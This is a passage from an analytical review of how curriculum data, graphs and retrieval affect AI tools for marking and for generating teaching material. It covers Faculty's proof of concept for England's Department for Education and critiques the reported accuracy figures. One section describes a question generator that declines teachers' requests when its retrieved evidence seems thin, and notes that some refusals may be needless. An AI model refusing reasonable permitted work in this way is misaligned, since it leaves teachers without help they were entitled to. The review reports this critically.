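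Another weakness is that the answers were rated by an automatic judge and not by teachers or students. On specific questions, the judge scored global search's answers higher for "learnability", or how well they would help a student learn, in more than 80% of comparisons, but in most subjects it found that the same answers agreed less well with the reference. Automatic judges are known to give higher scores to longer answers, which could explain this result.

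Jain and colleagues say GraphRAG uses 10 to 20 times as many resources as vector search. That is roughly right for the time per question, which averaged 4.7 seconds for vector search, 36.5 for GraphRAG's local search and 70.1 for its global search. The difference was far greater for indexing a subject, which took 11 seconds for vector search and 36 minutes for GraphRAG, about 190 times as long. GraphRAG's indexing also took some 4,000 calls to a language model. A school could reuse the index for many classes if the texts stayed the same.

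They also had GPT-4.1-Nano choose a search method for each question. This combination agreed with the reference answers more often than any single method. But they based the rules for choosing on the results of the first test, which used the same questions, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

### Altered textbooks and false documents

In a second study, Jain and colleagues used 3,005 multiple-choice questions about five secondary-school textbooks in which other researchers had changed some of the facts. One altered passage states that night-vision goggles detect ultraviolet light, when they detect infrared. The wrong options include the real-world fact, so a model that relies on its memory will get the question wrong. All three systems were instructed to trust the supplied text.

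When the systems searched whole textbooks, GraphRAG local was the most accurate on the biology, geography and history books, which have between 146,000 and 258,000 words. Vector search matched or slightly outperformed GraphRAG local on the chemistry and physics books, which are about half that length or less. Vector search was also generally the most accurate when the systems had only the right passage, or about 9,500 words around it.

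These results are more reliable than the win rates because each question has one right answer. They suggest that a graph can help find a precise fact in a long, dense book. However, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of subject with only five books.

False documents can reduce a model's accuracy more when they are converted into a graph than when they are supplied as text. GPT-4o-mini answered 71% of questions correctly when Amamou and colleagues gave it false documents as ordinary text, but 11% when they gave it a graph that GraphRAG had built from the same documents, with essentially the same instructions. The model may be less likely to reject a false claim once extraction has reduced it to a short statement without its original context.

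On questions that required combining several accurate documents, the graph raised the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5 from 55% to 84%. GPT-4o-mini scored 82% with the text and 80% with the graph, although a prompt written for the task raised its score with the graph to 88%. The stronger model could apparently connect the facts with less help.

### Grading students' short answers

Chu and colleagues applied graphs to marking. A language model graded students' answers to six science tasks for American schools, using retrieved marking guidance. The table shows grading accuracy, the share of answers given the correct mark, averaged over the six tasks for each of the three things the tasks assess.

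| What the mark assesses | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | GraphRAG local | HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific content | 0.389 | 0.409 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Scientific practices, such as explaining evidence | 0.309 | 0.322 | 0.535 | 0.649 |
| Ideas shared across the sciences | 0.334 | 0.321 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

For scientific practices, HippoRAG scored 0.649 and plain retrieval 0.322. Chu and colleagues argue that students' answers often share few words with the relevant marking criteria, so plain retrieval misses criteria that HippoRAG can reach through links.

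In a task about making soap, students had to explain why a change in properties is evidence of a chemical reaction. Without the marking criteria, the model tended to accept any answer that mentioned a change, and only 4% of its marks were correct, compared with 85% when it used HippoRAG.

The retrieved material for this task included sample answers with their marks. One sample matched a student's answer almost word for word, including the misspelling "salubility". A model can mark such an answer correctly by copying the sample's mark, so the improvement may come from the content of the retrieved text as well as from the graph. HippoRAG still scored 0.550 for scientific practices when it searched only background knowledge, so the samples probably don't explain all of the improvement.

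The test is also small, as the reported fractions imply about 30 to 46 answers per task. For the first task, they also imply that the plain system marked 30 answers and the graph system 37, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Without the soap task, where the gain was largest, HippoRAG averages 0.61 for scientific practices and plain retrieval averages 0.37. The advantage remains large, but a fairer test would give both systems the same guidance and remove any sample that matches a student's answer.

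### Agentic retrieval

A graph records the connections between facts before anyone asks a question, whereas in agentic retrieval the language model searches for them as it works. After each search, software adds the results to the conversation, and the model either answers or searches again, perhaps using a name from those results.

Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, compared nine set-ups on questions about medicine and biology. One question was which gene is involved in a certain transport process, is found in a certain part of the cell and takes part in a certain immune pathway. The collection has a document on each of about 129,000 genes, drugs, diseases and other entities. A separate graph, PrimeKG, supplies 8.1 million relations between them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questions and listed the entities that fitted, which the researchers checked against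 the known answers.

| Set-up | First entity correct | Share of correct entities found, up to 20 listed |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeKG only | 13.8% | 14.7% |
| Similarity search and a graph extracted from the documents | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| Agent with similarity search and PrimeKG | 60.6% | 71.3% |
| Similarity search | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Similarity search and PrimeKG | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Agent with similarity search, a query rewriter and a reranker | 65.1% | 78.4% |
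| Agent with similarity search only | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| Similarity search over documents with PrimeKG relations added | 69.7% | 67.3% |

The agent with one tool got the first entity right more often than the agents with more tools. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of agent as the best approach overall, but one of the simplest set-ups did about equally well on that measure. It added each entity's direct relations to the end of its document as text, then ran an ordinary similarity search. The percentages are consistent with a test of 109 questions, in which case the two leading set-ups differ by one question. The agent had a clearer advantage in finding more of the correct entities.

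That advantage required a lot of computation. The agent made 4.2 searches per question on average and used 237,000 tokens, largely because the model reprocesses the whole conversation after each search. For a question about prostate cancer in farming areas of California, it searched 13 times, repeatedly ran out of room in its prompt and returned an incomplete answer.

Retrieving more text did not improve the answers in proportion. When the combined text and graph search followed more links, the share of correct entities that reached the prompt rose from 77.5% to 83.5%, but the share that the model included in its answer stayed at about 48%. An agent that sent several queries at once and skipped documents it had already seen retrieved 94.4% of the correct entities, but its first entity was correct for only 54.1% of questions.

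Position in the prompt was one reason. In one set-up, the model used 85.5% of the correct entities that appeared in the first tenth of the prompt, and far fewer of those further down. The scoring also exaggerates the gap. One question asks for "an investigational" drug of a certain type that researchers have studied for high blood pressure. The model named one, as a person probably would, but the answer key lists 14, so the scoring counted 13 as missed.

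The study used one model and one collection, and it did not measure hallucination.

### Structure that people defined

Chen and colleagues' study is one of the few to test a graph that a language model did not extract. The graph, PrimeKG, combines existing biomedical databases. Similarity search got the first entity right for 64.2% of questions with PrimeKG and 56.0% with the extracted graph, a difference of nine questions. However, PrimeKG contains relations that are missing from the plain documents, so the two graphs differ in content as well as link quality.

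Adding those relations to the documents as text raised the similarity search score from 61.5% to 69.7%, a larger gain than searching the graph itself produced. For these questions, having the relations in the store seems to have mattered more than following them step by step. The equivalent in a curriculum store would be to write a unit's prerequisites into its text, which requires someone to have recorded them.

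Kovalskii and colleagues come closer to testing structure alone, because all their systems searched the same documents. People had organised these by housing development, 15 in all, with five sections for each, such as apartments and security. In the structured system, a language model chose the development and section, and similarity search then looked only there. Its answers were fully grounded for 96.5% of the 600 questions, compared with 73.3% for plain retrieval. Plain retrieval's top chunk came from the wrong development 44% of the time.

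With the development and section written into each chunk before embedding, and a reranker added, the top-ranked chunk always came from the right development. But only 82.3% of the answers were fully grounded, possibly because some of the other nine chunks given to the model came from other developments and misled it. The structured search excludes those chunks whenever it chooses the right section.

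The test strongly favours the structured system. The documents came from templates and were almost identical except for names and numbers, which makes them especially hard for embeddings to tell apart. Every question also began by naming the development and section, so the model had little to work out. A teacher who asks for "something on fractions" gives a system much less information. The same language model generated the documents, wrote the questions and judged the answers.

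None of these studies compares an expert-built graph with a model-extracted one that covers the same facts, so the gains and losses reported for GraphRAG and HippoRAG may not apply to the graphs built by curriculum experts that some education products already use. An expert-built graph should contain fewer false links, but a correct link can still lead to material that the question doesn't need.

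## A development report: codifying the National Curriculum in England

In late 2023, Faculty began building a proof of concept for the Department for Education, a tool that marks writing by Year 4 pupils. It finds errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar, identifies the year in which the National Curriculum introduces each point, and drafts feedback and worksheets. Software developers, rather than a language model, wrote the tool's structured content. Faculty used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and described the results in *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education*. The government later cited accuracy figures of 67% and 92% when it announced a national store of teaching content.

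### From a missing capital letter to a worksheet

Faculty's appendix lists 14 codified requirements from Years 1 to 4: seven for spelling, four for punctuation and three for grammar. The tool applies them in five steps:

1. LanguageTool, an open-source checker with fixed rules, looks for errors and suggests corrections. Other software discards false alarms about names.
2. The tool matches each error to a requirement. It tries a lookup table of ten LanguageTool error codes first, then a set of rules. If neither works, a GPT model chooses from the list of requirements.
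3. The tool corrects these errors in the text. If LanguageTool suggests both "cakes" and "cats" for "caks", a GPT model picks the one that fits the sentence.
4. GPT-4 searches the corrected text for errors that depend on context, such as "Their going to the park".
5. GPT-4-turbo receives the essay and the full list of errors. It writes feedback for the teacher, feedback for the pupil and four worksheets.

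One of the test essays, about ballet shoes, begins with "have" instead of "Have". LanguageTool has a code for sentences that start with a small letter, and the lookup table links that code to the requirement for capital letters.

| Field | Codified requirement | Error in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Punctuation | Punctuation |
| Subtype | Capital letter | Capital letter |
| School year | 1 | 1 |
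| Text and correction | "i live in England" → "I live in England" | "have" → "Have" |
| Position | None | Character 30, length 4 |
| Detection | LanguageTool and GPT | LanguageTool, through the lookup table |

In its feedback to the teacher, GPT-4-turbo wrote that the pupil had trouble with capital letters at the start of sentences, a Year 1 skill. On the worksheet, the pupil was to rewrite the sentence and another in which "christmas" lacked its capital. The record gave the year in which schools teach capital letters, so the model didn't have to rely on its training for it.

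Mistakes in the early steps also reach the feedback. In a story about a child creeping downstairs at night, GPT-4 suggested a comma after "staring" in "staring at the ceiling". The tool classed this as a missing comma after a fronted adverbial, a phrase at the start of a sentence that describes the action. But "staring" doesn't start the sentence and needs no comma, so a pupil who followed the advice would add an error. Assigning an error to the wrong year can also do harm, because Faculty's prompt told the model to sound more concerned about errors from Years 1 and 2.

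### Full text and similarity retrieval

Faculty found that codification worked much better than either putting the full curriculum text in the prompt or retrieving parts of it. With the full text, the GPT models very often could not match an error to a requirement, and the matches they did make were almost always wrong or inconsistent. Using the full text also cost about seven times as much as using the codified records, because OpenAI charges for every token in the prompt.

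Similarity retrieval was cheaper than using the full text, but it often returned passages unrelated to the errors. The curriculum describes what pupils should learn and rarely contains the particular mistake a child has made, so the search matched the subject of the essay instead of the type of error. For example, given a story about the *Titanic* with a missing capital letter, such a search might return a passage about describing settings.

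Faculty gives no accuracy figure for the retrieval or full-text version. *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* also does not report the embedding model, chunk size or exact search query. The explanation for the failure is plausible, but it suggests that the query was as much at fault as the search method. LanguageTool had already identified many of the errors, and a query such as "capital letter at the start of a sentence" would have been much more likely to find the right passage than one drawn from the essay.

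Codification also cut the curriculum to 14 requirements, few enough to fit in a single prompt, so the model no longer had to search a long document. It added examples of errors with their corrections, and Faculty found that longer definitions with more examples improved results further. The gain could therefore come from the shorter text, the added examples or the structured format. Faculty could have separated these effects by giving the model the same requirements and examples as ordinary prose.

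Two of Faculty's other experiments suggest that format alone may matter little. The developers changed the layout of the prompts for feedback and worksheets but kept the same instructions, in one case turning a long prompt with headings and lists into a single sentence with almost no commas. The scores barely changed, falling from 67.0 to 66.8 out of 100 for feedback and from 72.7 to 72.0 for worksheets. Writing feedback is a different task from classifying errors, so this is only indirect evidence.

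The full-text result may also be out of date, because later models are much better at using long documents. A longer prompt would still cost more, because it uses more tokens. Faculty does recommend retrieval for checking whether a pupil's answer is correct. The system would search the curriculum for the right answer, and a language model would compare the two.

### Where 67% and 92% come from

The UK government announced the figures in a press release of 28 August 2024, *Teachers to get more trustworthy AI tech*. It said Department for Education tests, published the same day, had shown that using curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil assessments could raise accuracy to 92%, from 67% "when no targeted data was provided to a large language model".

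Faculty's technical report came out that day, and the figures almost certainly come from its timeline of improvements to the error detector. The test set had 47 sentences with one error each. A result counted as correct only if the tool located the error and matched it to the right requirement.

| Version of the tool | Date | Accuracy in the timeline | Correct | Wrong type or position | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
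| LanguageTool for detection | 22 December 2023 | 33% | 12 (26%) | 14 | 21 |
| GPT detection added | 8 January 2024 | 67% | 30 (64%) | 15 | 2 |
| Better matching to the curriculum | 18 January 2024 | 85% | 38 (81%) | 7 | 2 |
| Further improvements | 26 January 2024 | 92% | 43 (91%) | 4 | 0 |

The first three percentages in the timeline do not match the counts elsewhere in *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education*, and Faculty does not explain the differences. More seriously, the 67% version already used curriculum data. Even the first version matched LanguageTool's findings to curriculum requirements, and the second added GPT to find more errors. The government was therefore wrong to describe 67% as the accuracy of a language model without targeted data.

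A language model with no curriculum data would be an odd baseline for this test. To score a point, the tool had to assign each error to one of Faculty's own categories, which a model that had never seen them could hardly do.

Better use of the curriculum explains part of the rise from 67% to 92%. For the January 18 version, Faculty wrote new matching rules, including one that checks a correction against the list of prefixes pupils should know. For the final version, it expanded the definitions of the requirements. But in both rounds it also improved how the tool located errors. In one of Faculty's examples, a sentence contains "fair" three times, but only the last should be "fare". The developers had the model also return the surrounding words so the software could identify which "fair" to correct. That fix is unrelated to educational content, and Faculty does not report how many of the 13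 extra correct answers came from it.

The choice of language model made at least as large a difference as the data, to which the government attributed a 25-point gain. With the larger version of LanguageTool, accuracy was 63% with GPT-3.5-turbo, 88% with GPT-4-turbo and 92% with GPT-4, a gain of 29 points from changing the model. With no GPT model, accuracy was 52%, about double that of the first version, so the improved curriculum rules probably helped considerably too.

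Faculty recommended the smaller version of LanguageTool with GPT-4, which scored 88% for accuracy, over the set-up that scored 92%. Hosting the larger version of LanguageTool cost £80.67 a month, compared with £4.44 for the smaller one.

With only 47 sentences, all these percentages are imprecise. The 95% interval is about 50% to 76% for 30 correct answers and 80% to 97% for 43. The intervals don't overlap, so the improvement on these sentences is unlikely to be due to chance. But Faculty used the same sentences to find weaknesses in the tool and to measure its progress, so part of the gain may be specific to them. The sentences also suited the tool unusually well because GPT had written them from the codified requirements, whereas a child's writing can contain errors that fit none of the 14.

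### Results on longer texts

The tool did much worse on whole essays, which are what teachers mark. Faculty built 40 longer texts by joining 20 of the test sentences for each. It also made 11 essays that were more realistic, by correcting real pupils' work and then inserting known errors.

| Test texts | Errors missed | Wrong type or position |
|---|---|---|
| 47 single sentences | 0% | 9% |
| 40 texts of 20 sentences | 22% | 25% |
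| 11 pupil essays with inserted errors | 41% | 46% |

Faculty calls this performance "slightly degraded", which is a generous description. If the tool missed 41% of the errors in the pupil essays, it cannot have dealt correctly with more than 59%. The true figure is probably lower. Faculty describes the 46% as a "misdetection or false discovery rate" without defining it. If it is the share of the tool's detections that had the wrong type or position, then the tool found and classified only about a third of the errors correctly:

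$$0.59\times(1-0.46)\approx0.32$$

Some of the drop may come from the scoring. Faculty's software had trouble matching the tool's detections to the known errors when a sentence contained several errors, so it may have marked some correct detections as wrong. On the other hand, all the errors in the test were artificial. Chen and colleagues found planted hallucinations much easier to detect than natural ones, and the same may be true of planted spelling mistakes.

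Every sentence in the single-sentence test contained an error, so the test also could not measure how often the tool raises false alarms in correct writing. False alarms waste teachers' time and may confuse pupils. The unnecessary comma after "staring" was a false alarm among the first four errors the tool listed for that story.

### Guidance documents and feedback

Curriculum requirements determine which errors the tool looks for. Faculty also tested whether general advice about good teaching would improve the tool's feedback. The advice came from a guide to feedback by the Education Endowment Foundation, an education charity, and from the government's framework for training teachers. Faculty either turned the advice into short instructions or quoted it unedited in the prompt.

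GPT gave scores out of 100 to the feedback on the 11 essays, using criteria such as whether the feedback named specific errors and explained how to improve. Software added scores for readability and conciseness. The ± figures show the spread in scores.

| Versions compared | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, then with instructions based on the guidance | 65.2 ± 4.3 | 67.3 ± 5.5 |
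| Standard prompt, then with quotations from the guidance | 67.0 ± 5.7 | 66.9 ± 3.5 |
| Instructions based on the guidance, then quotations | 68.3 ± 3.2 | 65.9 ± 3.5 |
| Very short prompt, then the full prompt | 65.6 ± 2.6 | 66.6 ± 3.4 |

None of the differences is large relative to the spread in scores. Faculty concludes that GPT had already learned how to write good feedback during training, so the guidance mainly made the prompt longer and more expensive. The scoring criteria came from the same guidance documents, which should have favoured the versions that included the guidance, but those versions still did no better.

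In the last comparison, the very short prompt contained little more than the essay and a request for feedback. The full prompt added detailed instructions and the list of errors with their school years. This extra material changed what the feedback contained but left the average score about the same. The score for naming specific errors rose from 70.9 to 82.7, while the score for encouraging reflection fell from 62.7 to 50.5.

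The weight these results deserve depends on how well GPT can judge feedback. Faculty checked this by damaging one piece of feedback in five increasingly severe ways, and the score fell from 67.2 to 32.0. Scoring the same text repeatedly also gave similar results. GPT could therefore recognise very poor feedback, but Faculty did not compare GPT's scores with teachers' ratings. The criteria also did not cover whether the feedback assigned an error to the right school year, which was a main purpose of codification. The experiments suggest that general teaching advice adds little, but they don't test the value of the curriculum records.

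Examples in the prompt could make the output worse. When the developers added six multiple-choice questions to the worksheet prompt, the model wrote only multiple-choice questions, and the variety score fell from 54.2 to 34.5.

Teachers were mostly positive about the tool. Six of them rated its output for three essays each. Of the 18 ratings for each type of text, 13 were 4 or 5 out of 5 for the teacher feedback, 10 for the pupil feedback and 14 for the worksheets. The teachers liked seeing the expected school year for each error. Some thought the feedback was too long, or that it treated careless slips as gaps in knowledge. Other testers pointed out that a Year 4 pupil might not understand a term like "fronted adverbial". The teachers did not see a version without curriculum data, so their ratings can't show how much the data contributed.

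### The Content Store

The government announced the Content Store in the same press release as the 92% figure, setting aside £3 million for the store and £1 million for companies to build marking and feedback tools with it. Cumiskey reported the accuracy claim in the newspaper Schools Week as a rise of "a quarter" (*£3m government AI 'content store' to help teachers plan lessons*). The rise from 67% to 92% is 25 percentage points, or 37% of the starting figure.

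The government also cited the proof of concept in its answers to applicants for the £1 million on Contracts Finder, as a demonstration that codified content can improve AI models' educational performance. The winners had to use the store in their tools. Sixteen companies received funding, according to the UK government's *AI teacher tools set to break down barriers to opportunity*.

Faculty won the contract for the store itself on 9 August 2024, 19 days before the technical report came out, according to the Department for Education's *Content Store Contract* (2026). The contract ran from September 2024 to September 2026, and a notice in January 2026 raised its value from £4.5 million to £6 million. Faculty therefore has a commercial interest in the store's success, which is a good reason to want independent tests.

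The best-known later result also comes from Faculty, which hosted hackathons in January, March and June 2025 where education companies built prototypes with the store's content. The UK government's *AI in education* describes these events as tests of how the content improved AI performance. In June, teams had one afternoon to improve tools they had started in March. The winning tool marked GCSE English writing by pupils aged about 16. O'Garro-Priddie (2025), in *Innovating EdTech with AI*, reported that the tool's marking accuracy increased by 32% when it used the store's data.

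O'Garro-Priddie, a manager at Faculty, doesn't explain how the team measured this result. A 32% increase could mean a rise from, for example, 50% to 66%, or from 50% to 82% if it refers to percentage points. O'Garro-Priddie also doesn't state how many essays the team marked, who set the correct marks, or whether the tool without the store had the same marking criteria from another source. If it had no criteria, almost any relevant document might have helped. The result is encouraging, but it can't show what the store adds beyond material a developer could already get elsewhere.

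In a February 2026 answer to Parliament, the minister Baroness Smith of Malvern said that the pilot phase had ended and promised a full report on it before the end of the academic year (Parallel Parliament, *Pupils*, 2026). The pilot had included a small amount of anonymised pupil work, with parents' written permission, but the public version would contain none.

The public beta differs considerably from the proof of concept. According to its documentation, the Department for Education has split files into chunks of about 500 tokens and prepared them for search by meaning. Developers can request embeddings for whole files and filter by publisher or tags, such as a version number. They can also fetch a chunk by its identifier and list files changed since a given date, which helps them replace outdated guidance.

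These features support both similarity retrieval and selection by label. But a 500-token chunk of curriculum text is much closer to the material that failed in Faculty's retrieval version than to a record for capital letters. A developer who embeds a pupil's essay and searches the store for similar chunks could have the same problem, getting results that match the essay's topic and not its errors. The evidence for codification therefore applies only where the store supplies codified records or developers create their own from its documents.

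The organisations in the Department for Education's support programme may provide better evidence. They have regular sessions with the technical team, early access to experimental features and the chance to request new ones. The programme excludes AI tutors and chatbots for pupils. A participant could measure what the store contributes to marking by running the same tool with and without the store's content on essays that teachers had already marked. The participant would have to supply the essays, because the public store has no pupil work.

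## Experiments in generating curriculum-aligned teaching material

Curriculum content can help a language model write a lesson or an exam question in two ways. A syllabus lists what pupils of a given age should learn, such as "add and subtract integers", and should mainly improve curriculum alignment. Checked text, such as a textbook page that works through −1 − (−4) on a number line, provides facts and examples to use and should mainly improve groundedness. Many experiments supply both at once and compare the output with that from a prompt that has neither.

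Without this help, the results are often poor. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which trainee teachers' AI-assisted plans only partly matched the curriculum, and ChatGPT's first-grade science plans contained factual errors and made-up resources.

### Writing to a syllabus item

In *COGENT*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models curriculum requirements but no source text. They divided the elementary part of an American framework, the Next Generation Science Standards, into 29 science concepts and 79 core ideas, with learning outcomes for each grade. The models wrote short reading passages on questions such as "Why do turtles have hard shells?"

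The plain prompt included the grade, the question and a word count. The COGENT prompt added the concept, core idea, learning outcome and target reading level. The researchers supplied the right syllabus item each time, so the system did not need to search for it.

Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three passages for each core idea, and Claude rated them. Average alignment rose from 4.08 out of 5 with the plain prompt to 4.62 with the COGENT prompt. An automatic classifier also tried to match each passage to the syllabus item it covered, choosing among the items for the same concept. It correctly matched 65% of GPT-4o's passages with the plain prompt and 79% with the COGENT prompt. The other two models improved by similar amounts.

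The plain passages for the youngest pupils scored about two and a half grades too high on readability formulas. The COGENT passages were closer to the target, probably because the prompt specified a reading level. This improvement is therefore weak evidence of the value of the syllabus item itself.

The researchers also compared the two prompts with 50 passages by human authors, using the same topics and lengths:

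| Claude's rating, out of 5 | Plain prompt | COGENT prompt | Human authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum alignment | 3.23 | 4.15 | 3.49 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.47 | 4.58 | 4.16 |

The human passages came from textbooks and similar resources that may not have been written to these standards. The model had the standard in its prompt, which gave it an advantage on alignment. Six experienced science teachers also rated COGENT best on alignment, but they saw only five passages of each kind.

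Factual errors averaged less than 6%, even though the models had no source text. They had probably learned enough elementary science in training to explain turtle shells, and mainly needed the prompt to specify which idea to teach. That may not hold for more specialised subjects.

Lesson plans may also have to follow an official format. Vietnam's education ministry requires three kinds of learning objective and a four-step structure for classroom activities. In *ConnectED*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wrote these rules into the prompts of a lesson-planning system. Eighteen teachers rated their satisfaction with the full system at 4.7 out of 5. The rating fell to 3.8 without the automatic curriculum checker and to 3.6 with unstructured prompts to the same model.

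The researchers did not report how many official requirements each plan met, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of better alignment. Removing the teacher review stages also lowered satisfaction, to 3.9. The claimed time savings are uncertain too, because the paper gives lesson preparation time as 15 to 20 minutes in one place and 30 to 45 in another.

### Adding teachers' notes

In *Automated Generation of Curriculum-Aligned Multiple-Choice Questions for Malaysian Secondary Mathematics*, Abdul Wahid, Nadim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write questions in Malay about rational numbers for the first year of secondary school. Two of their four methods used only a prompt naming the subject and topic. The other two gave the model passages that similarity retrieval found in 84 checked pages of teachers' notes.

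Each method produced 100 questions, which software scored against the official one-page teaching plan. One score was the cosine similarity between the question and the closest learning standard in the plan. The other, which the researchers called validity, was the share of questions that a second retrieval system could plausibly answer using only the plan.

| Method | Similarity to the plan | "Valid" questions |
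|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.55 | 12% |
| Prompt with a fixed output format | 0.58 | 15% |
| Retrieval with standard chunks | 0.86 | 92% |
| Retrieval with chunks that follow the notes' layout | 0.89 | 96% |

The apparently enormous gains rest on a validity score that is hard to trust, and no teacher rated any of the questions. The published examples from the prompt-only methods ask for the definition of an integer and the value of 5 + (−3). Both topics are in the teaching plan, yet the test rejected at least 85% of the questions from these methods. One of the retrieval questions asks for the value of −1 − (−4) and refers students to a worked example in the notes. It is hard to see why a one-page plan would help a system answer that question but not 5 + (−3).

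Abdul Wahid and colleagues conclude that retrieval is essential for factual accuracy. However, they describe the questions written without it as often factually correct but generic. Their results are better evidence that retrieval brings questions closer to the local teaching material.

The study can't separate the effect of the requirements from that of the notes, because the prompt-only methods had neither. The plan would easily have fitted in the prompt. A fifth method with the plan but without the notes would have shown how much the model gained from knowing the learning standards.

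### Keeping the textbook's structure

COGENT and the main Malaysian comparison test generation with curriculum content against generation without it. Comparing the two Malaysian retrieval methods provides a small test of the effect of structure, because both searched the same notes. One method split the notes without regard to their layout, and the other tried to keep each worked example whole. The second produced four more valid questions out of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

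*TEACHMATEGPT* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more thorough test. The system generates exam questions in Bangla from Bangladesh's official Class 8 science textbook. Some are multiple-choice, and others come in sets of four, which follow a short scenario and increase in difficulty.

To build the index, software splits the book into chapters, lessons and sections, then cuts these into chunks of three sizes, up to about 3,600, 1,900 and 1,100 characters. It links each chunk to its neighbours and to the larger section it came from. A search combines embeddings with keywords, then follows the links to related passages. GPT-4o mini writes the questions.

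The researchers removed one component at a time and also tested other retrieval methods on the same book. One of these, CRAG, checks the search results and rewrites the query if the results are poor. GPT-4.1 scored the questions with RAGAS, and three science teachers rated a sample without knowing which version had produced each question.

| Version | Groundedness | Precision of retrieved text | Teachers' alignment rating, out of 5 |
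|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity retrieval | 0.68 | 0.54 | 2.40 |
| GraphRAG | 0.84 | 0.80 | 3.70 |
| CRAG | 0.86 | 0.84 | 3.85 |
| Full TeachMateGPT | 0.96 | 0.92 | 4.90 |
| Without the textbook index | 0.86 | 0.73 | 4.05 |
| Without added context from larger sections | 0.84 | 0.85 | 3.75 |
| Without removal of duplicate passages | 0.83 | 0.84 | 3.80 |
| Without screening of requests | 0.81 | 0.89 | 3.50 |
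| Without the final check | 0.79 | 0.90 | 3.25 |

The version without the textbook index is a better comparison for measuring the effect of structure than plain retrieval, which differs from the full system in too many ways. With the same book as the source, the index raised groundedness by 0.10, precision by 0.19 and the teachers' rating by 0.85 points. The index relies on the textbook's own order and headings, and has no separate record of prerequisites or learning objectives.

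One result casts doubt on the exact figures. Removing the final check should not have changed the questions, because the check only flags doubtful ones for the teacher. But groundedness fell by 0.17 and the teachers' rating by 1.65 points, the largest drop in each column. Perhaps the researchers left flagged questions out of the samples they scored, in which case the full system's scores cover only its better questions. The other comparisons come from the same evaluation and may have similar problems.

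Studies of question answering over course material also give mixed support for structuring the material. Wright (2026), in *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes*, had a language model rewrite course material as a wiki of linked pages. On questions that drew on several topics, all the answers from the wiki were grounded, compared with 64% from similarity retrieval over the original material. But Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering*, found that embedding-based retrieval was better than GraphRAG at finding the right page of a mathematics textbook.

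*MisEdu-RAG* (2026) describes a system that advises new mathematics teachers on pupils' misconceptions, using one layer of linked concepts and another of specific cases. Removing either layer made its retrieval and advice worse, but also removed the material in that layer, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

### Declining to write a question

TeachMateGPT declines to write a question if the search finds too little evidence. It lists the concepts in the request and calculates coverage:

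$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{requested concepts found in the retrieved text}}{\text{all requested concepts}}$$

If coverage is below a set threshold, the system asks the teacher for a more specific request. In a test, the full system declined two of 16 clear science requests. The system declined five when it searched with embeddings alone, three with keywords alone and four when it did not follow the links between chunks. Better search therefore seems to reduce refusals.

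Average coverage was 0.724 with the threshold and 0.649 without it. The rise may come from leaving the two declined requests out of the first average, rather than from the system finding better evidence. If they were left out and the search results were otherwise the same, their average coverage was only about 0.12, which is low enough to explain the rise.

Faria and colleagues did not record which requests the textbook could support, so nobody can tell whether the refusals were correct. Mohammadi's test of missing information did label the gaps, so it could count both unsupported claims and needless refusals. TeachMateGPT may refuse a reasonable request because the teacher used a synonym or the software misread a scanned page.

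A manual check found no invented facts in the scenarios of 55 creative questions or in about 15 multiple-choice questions. However, the system works only with text, so even questions fully grounded in the textbook's words can leave out an important part of Bangladesh's exams, which often include questions about circuit diagrams, cells and graphs.

### Official criteria for marking

For their marking system in New South Wales, Xu and colleagues codified much of the official guidance. The system uses similarity search to find relevant syllabus statements and checks that they cover the expected outcomes. It then writes marking criteria for each question and marks the student's answer against them.

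The researchers compared the full system's marks with those of one tutor on 37 questions. They also tested a simpler method, which gave GPT-5 a single prompt with the syllabus, the official meanings of instruction words and five marked examples. The simpler method agreed with the tutor better than the full system did, with a weighted kappa of 0.64. Both methods used official material, so the result concerns the full system's extra processing, not the value of the material.

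In a further test, the researchers gave the smaller GPT-5 nano randomly chosen learning outcomes from the syllabus, and its agreement with the tutor changed little. Supplying the correct outcome may do little to improve marking when the model already performs well in the subject, although 37 questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

The full system did better at explaining its marks. Two language models from other companies judged its explanations against the tutor's, and the system had 26 wins, 11 ties and no losses. Against GPT-5's explanations, it had 19 wins, 17 ties and one loss. But the judges' criteria came from the same official marking principles that the researchers had built into the system, which gave it an advantage.

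Codification can also turn a questionable interpretation into a fixed rule. One economics question asked students to "discuss" the consequences of a worsening current account deficit. The official definition of "discuss" allows points for, against or both, but the researchers had set the system to require both. The system gave 1 mark out of 4 to an answer that covered only the harmful effects, while the tutor gave it 4 and called it a model response. The system would repeat this mistake on every similar answer until someone corrected the rule.

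After the system went live on a study platform, staff or users overrode 92 of 3,166 marks (2.9%). The low rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the other marks were right, because people may not have checked them.

### How closely to follow the textbook

People do not always prefer a highly grounded answer. In *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer 51 student questions from a mathematics forum, using three different prompts for each. One prompt included no textbook content. The other two included the textbook section closest to the question by cosine similarity. They told the model that this section might be helpful if it was relevant (the "low guidance" prompt) or told it to refer to the section in its answer (the "high guidance" prompt).

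Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the answers. They preferred the low-guidance answers to both the high-guidance answers and those written without the textbook, with no clear preference between the other two. They did see the high-guidance answers as more grounded. The low-guidance answers were not noticeably more grounded than those written without the textbook, so the raters must have preferred them for some other reason.

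Poor retrieval may have contributed. The researchers judged about 71% of the retrieved sections to be at least on the right topic, but only a third to be even partly relevant to the question, so the high-guidance prompt often made the model refer to text of little use. However, they found no significant link between a section's relevance and the raters' preferences, perhaps because there were only 51 questions and the relevance ratings were inconsistent.

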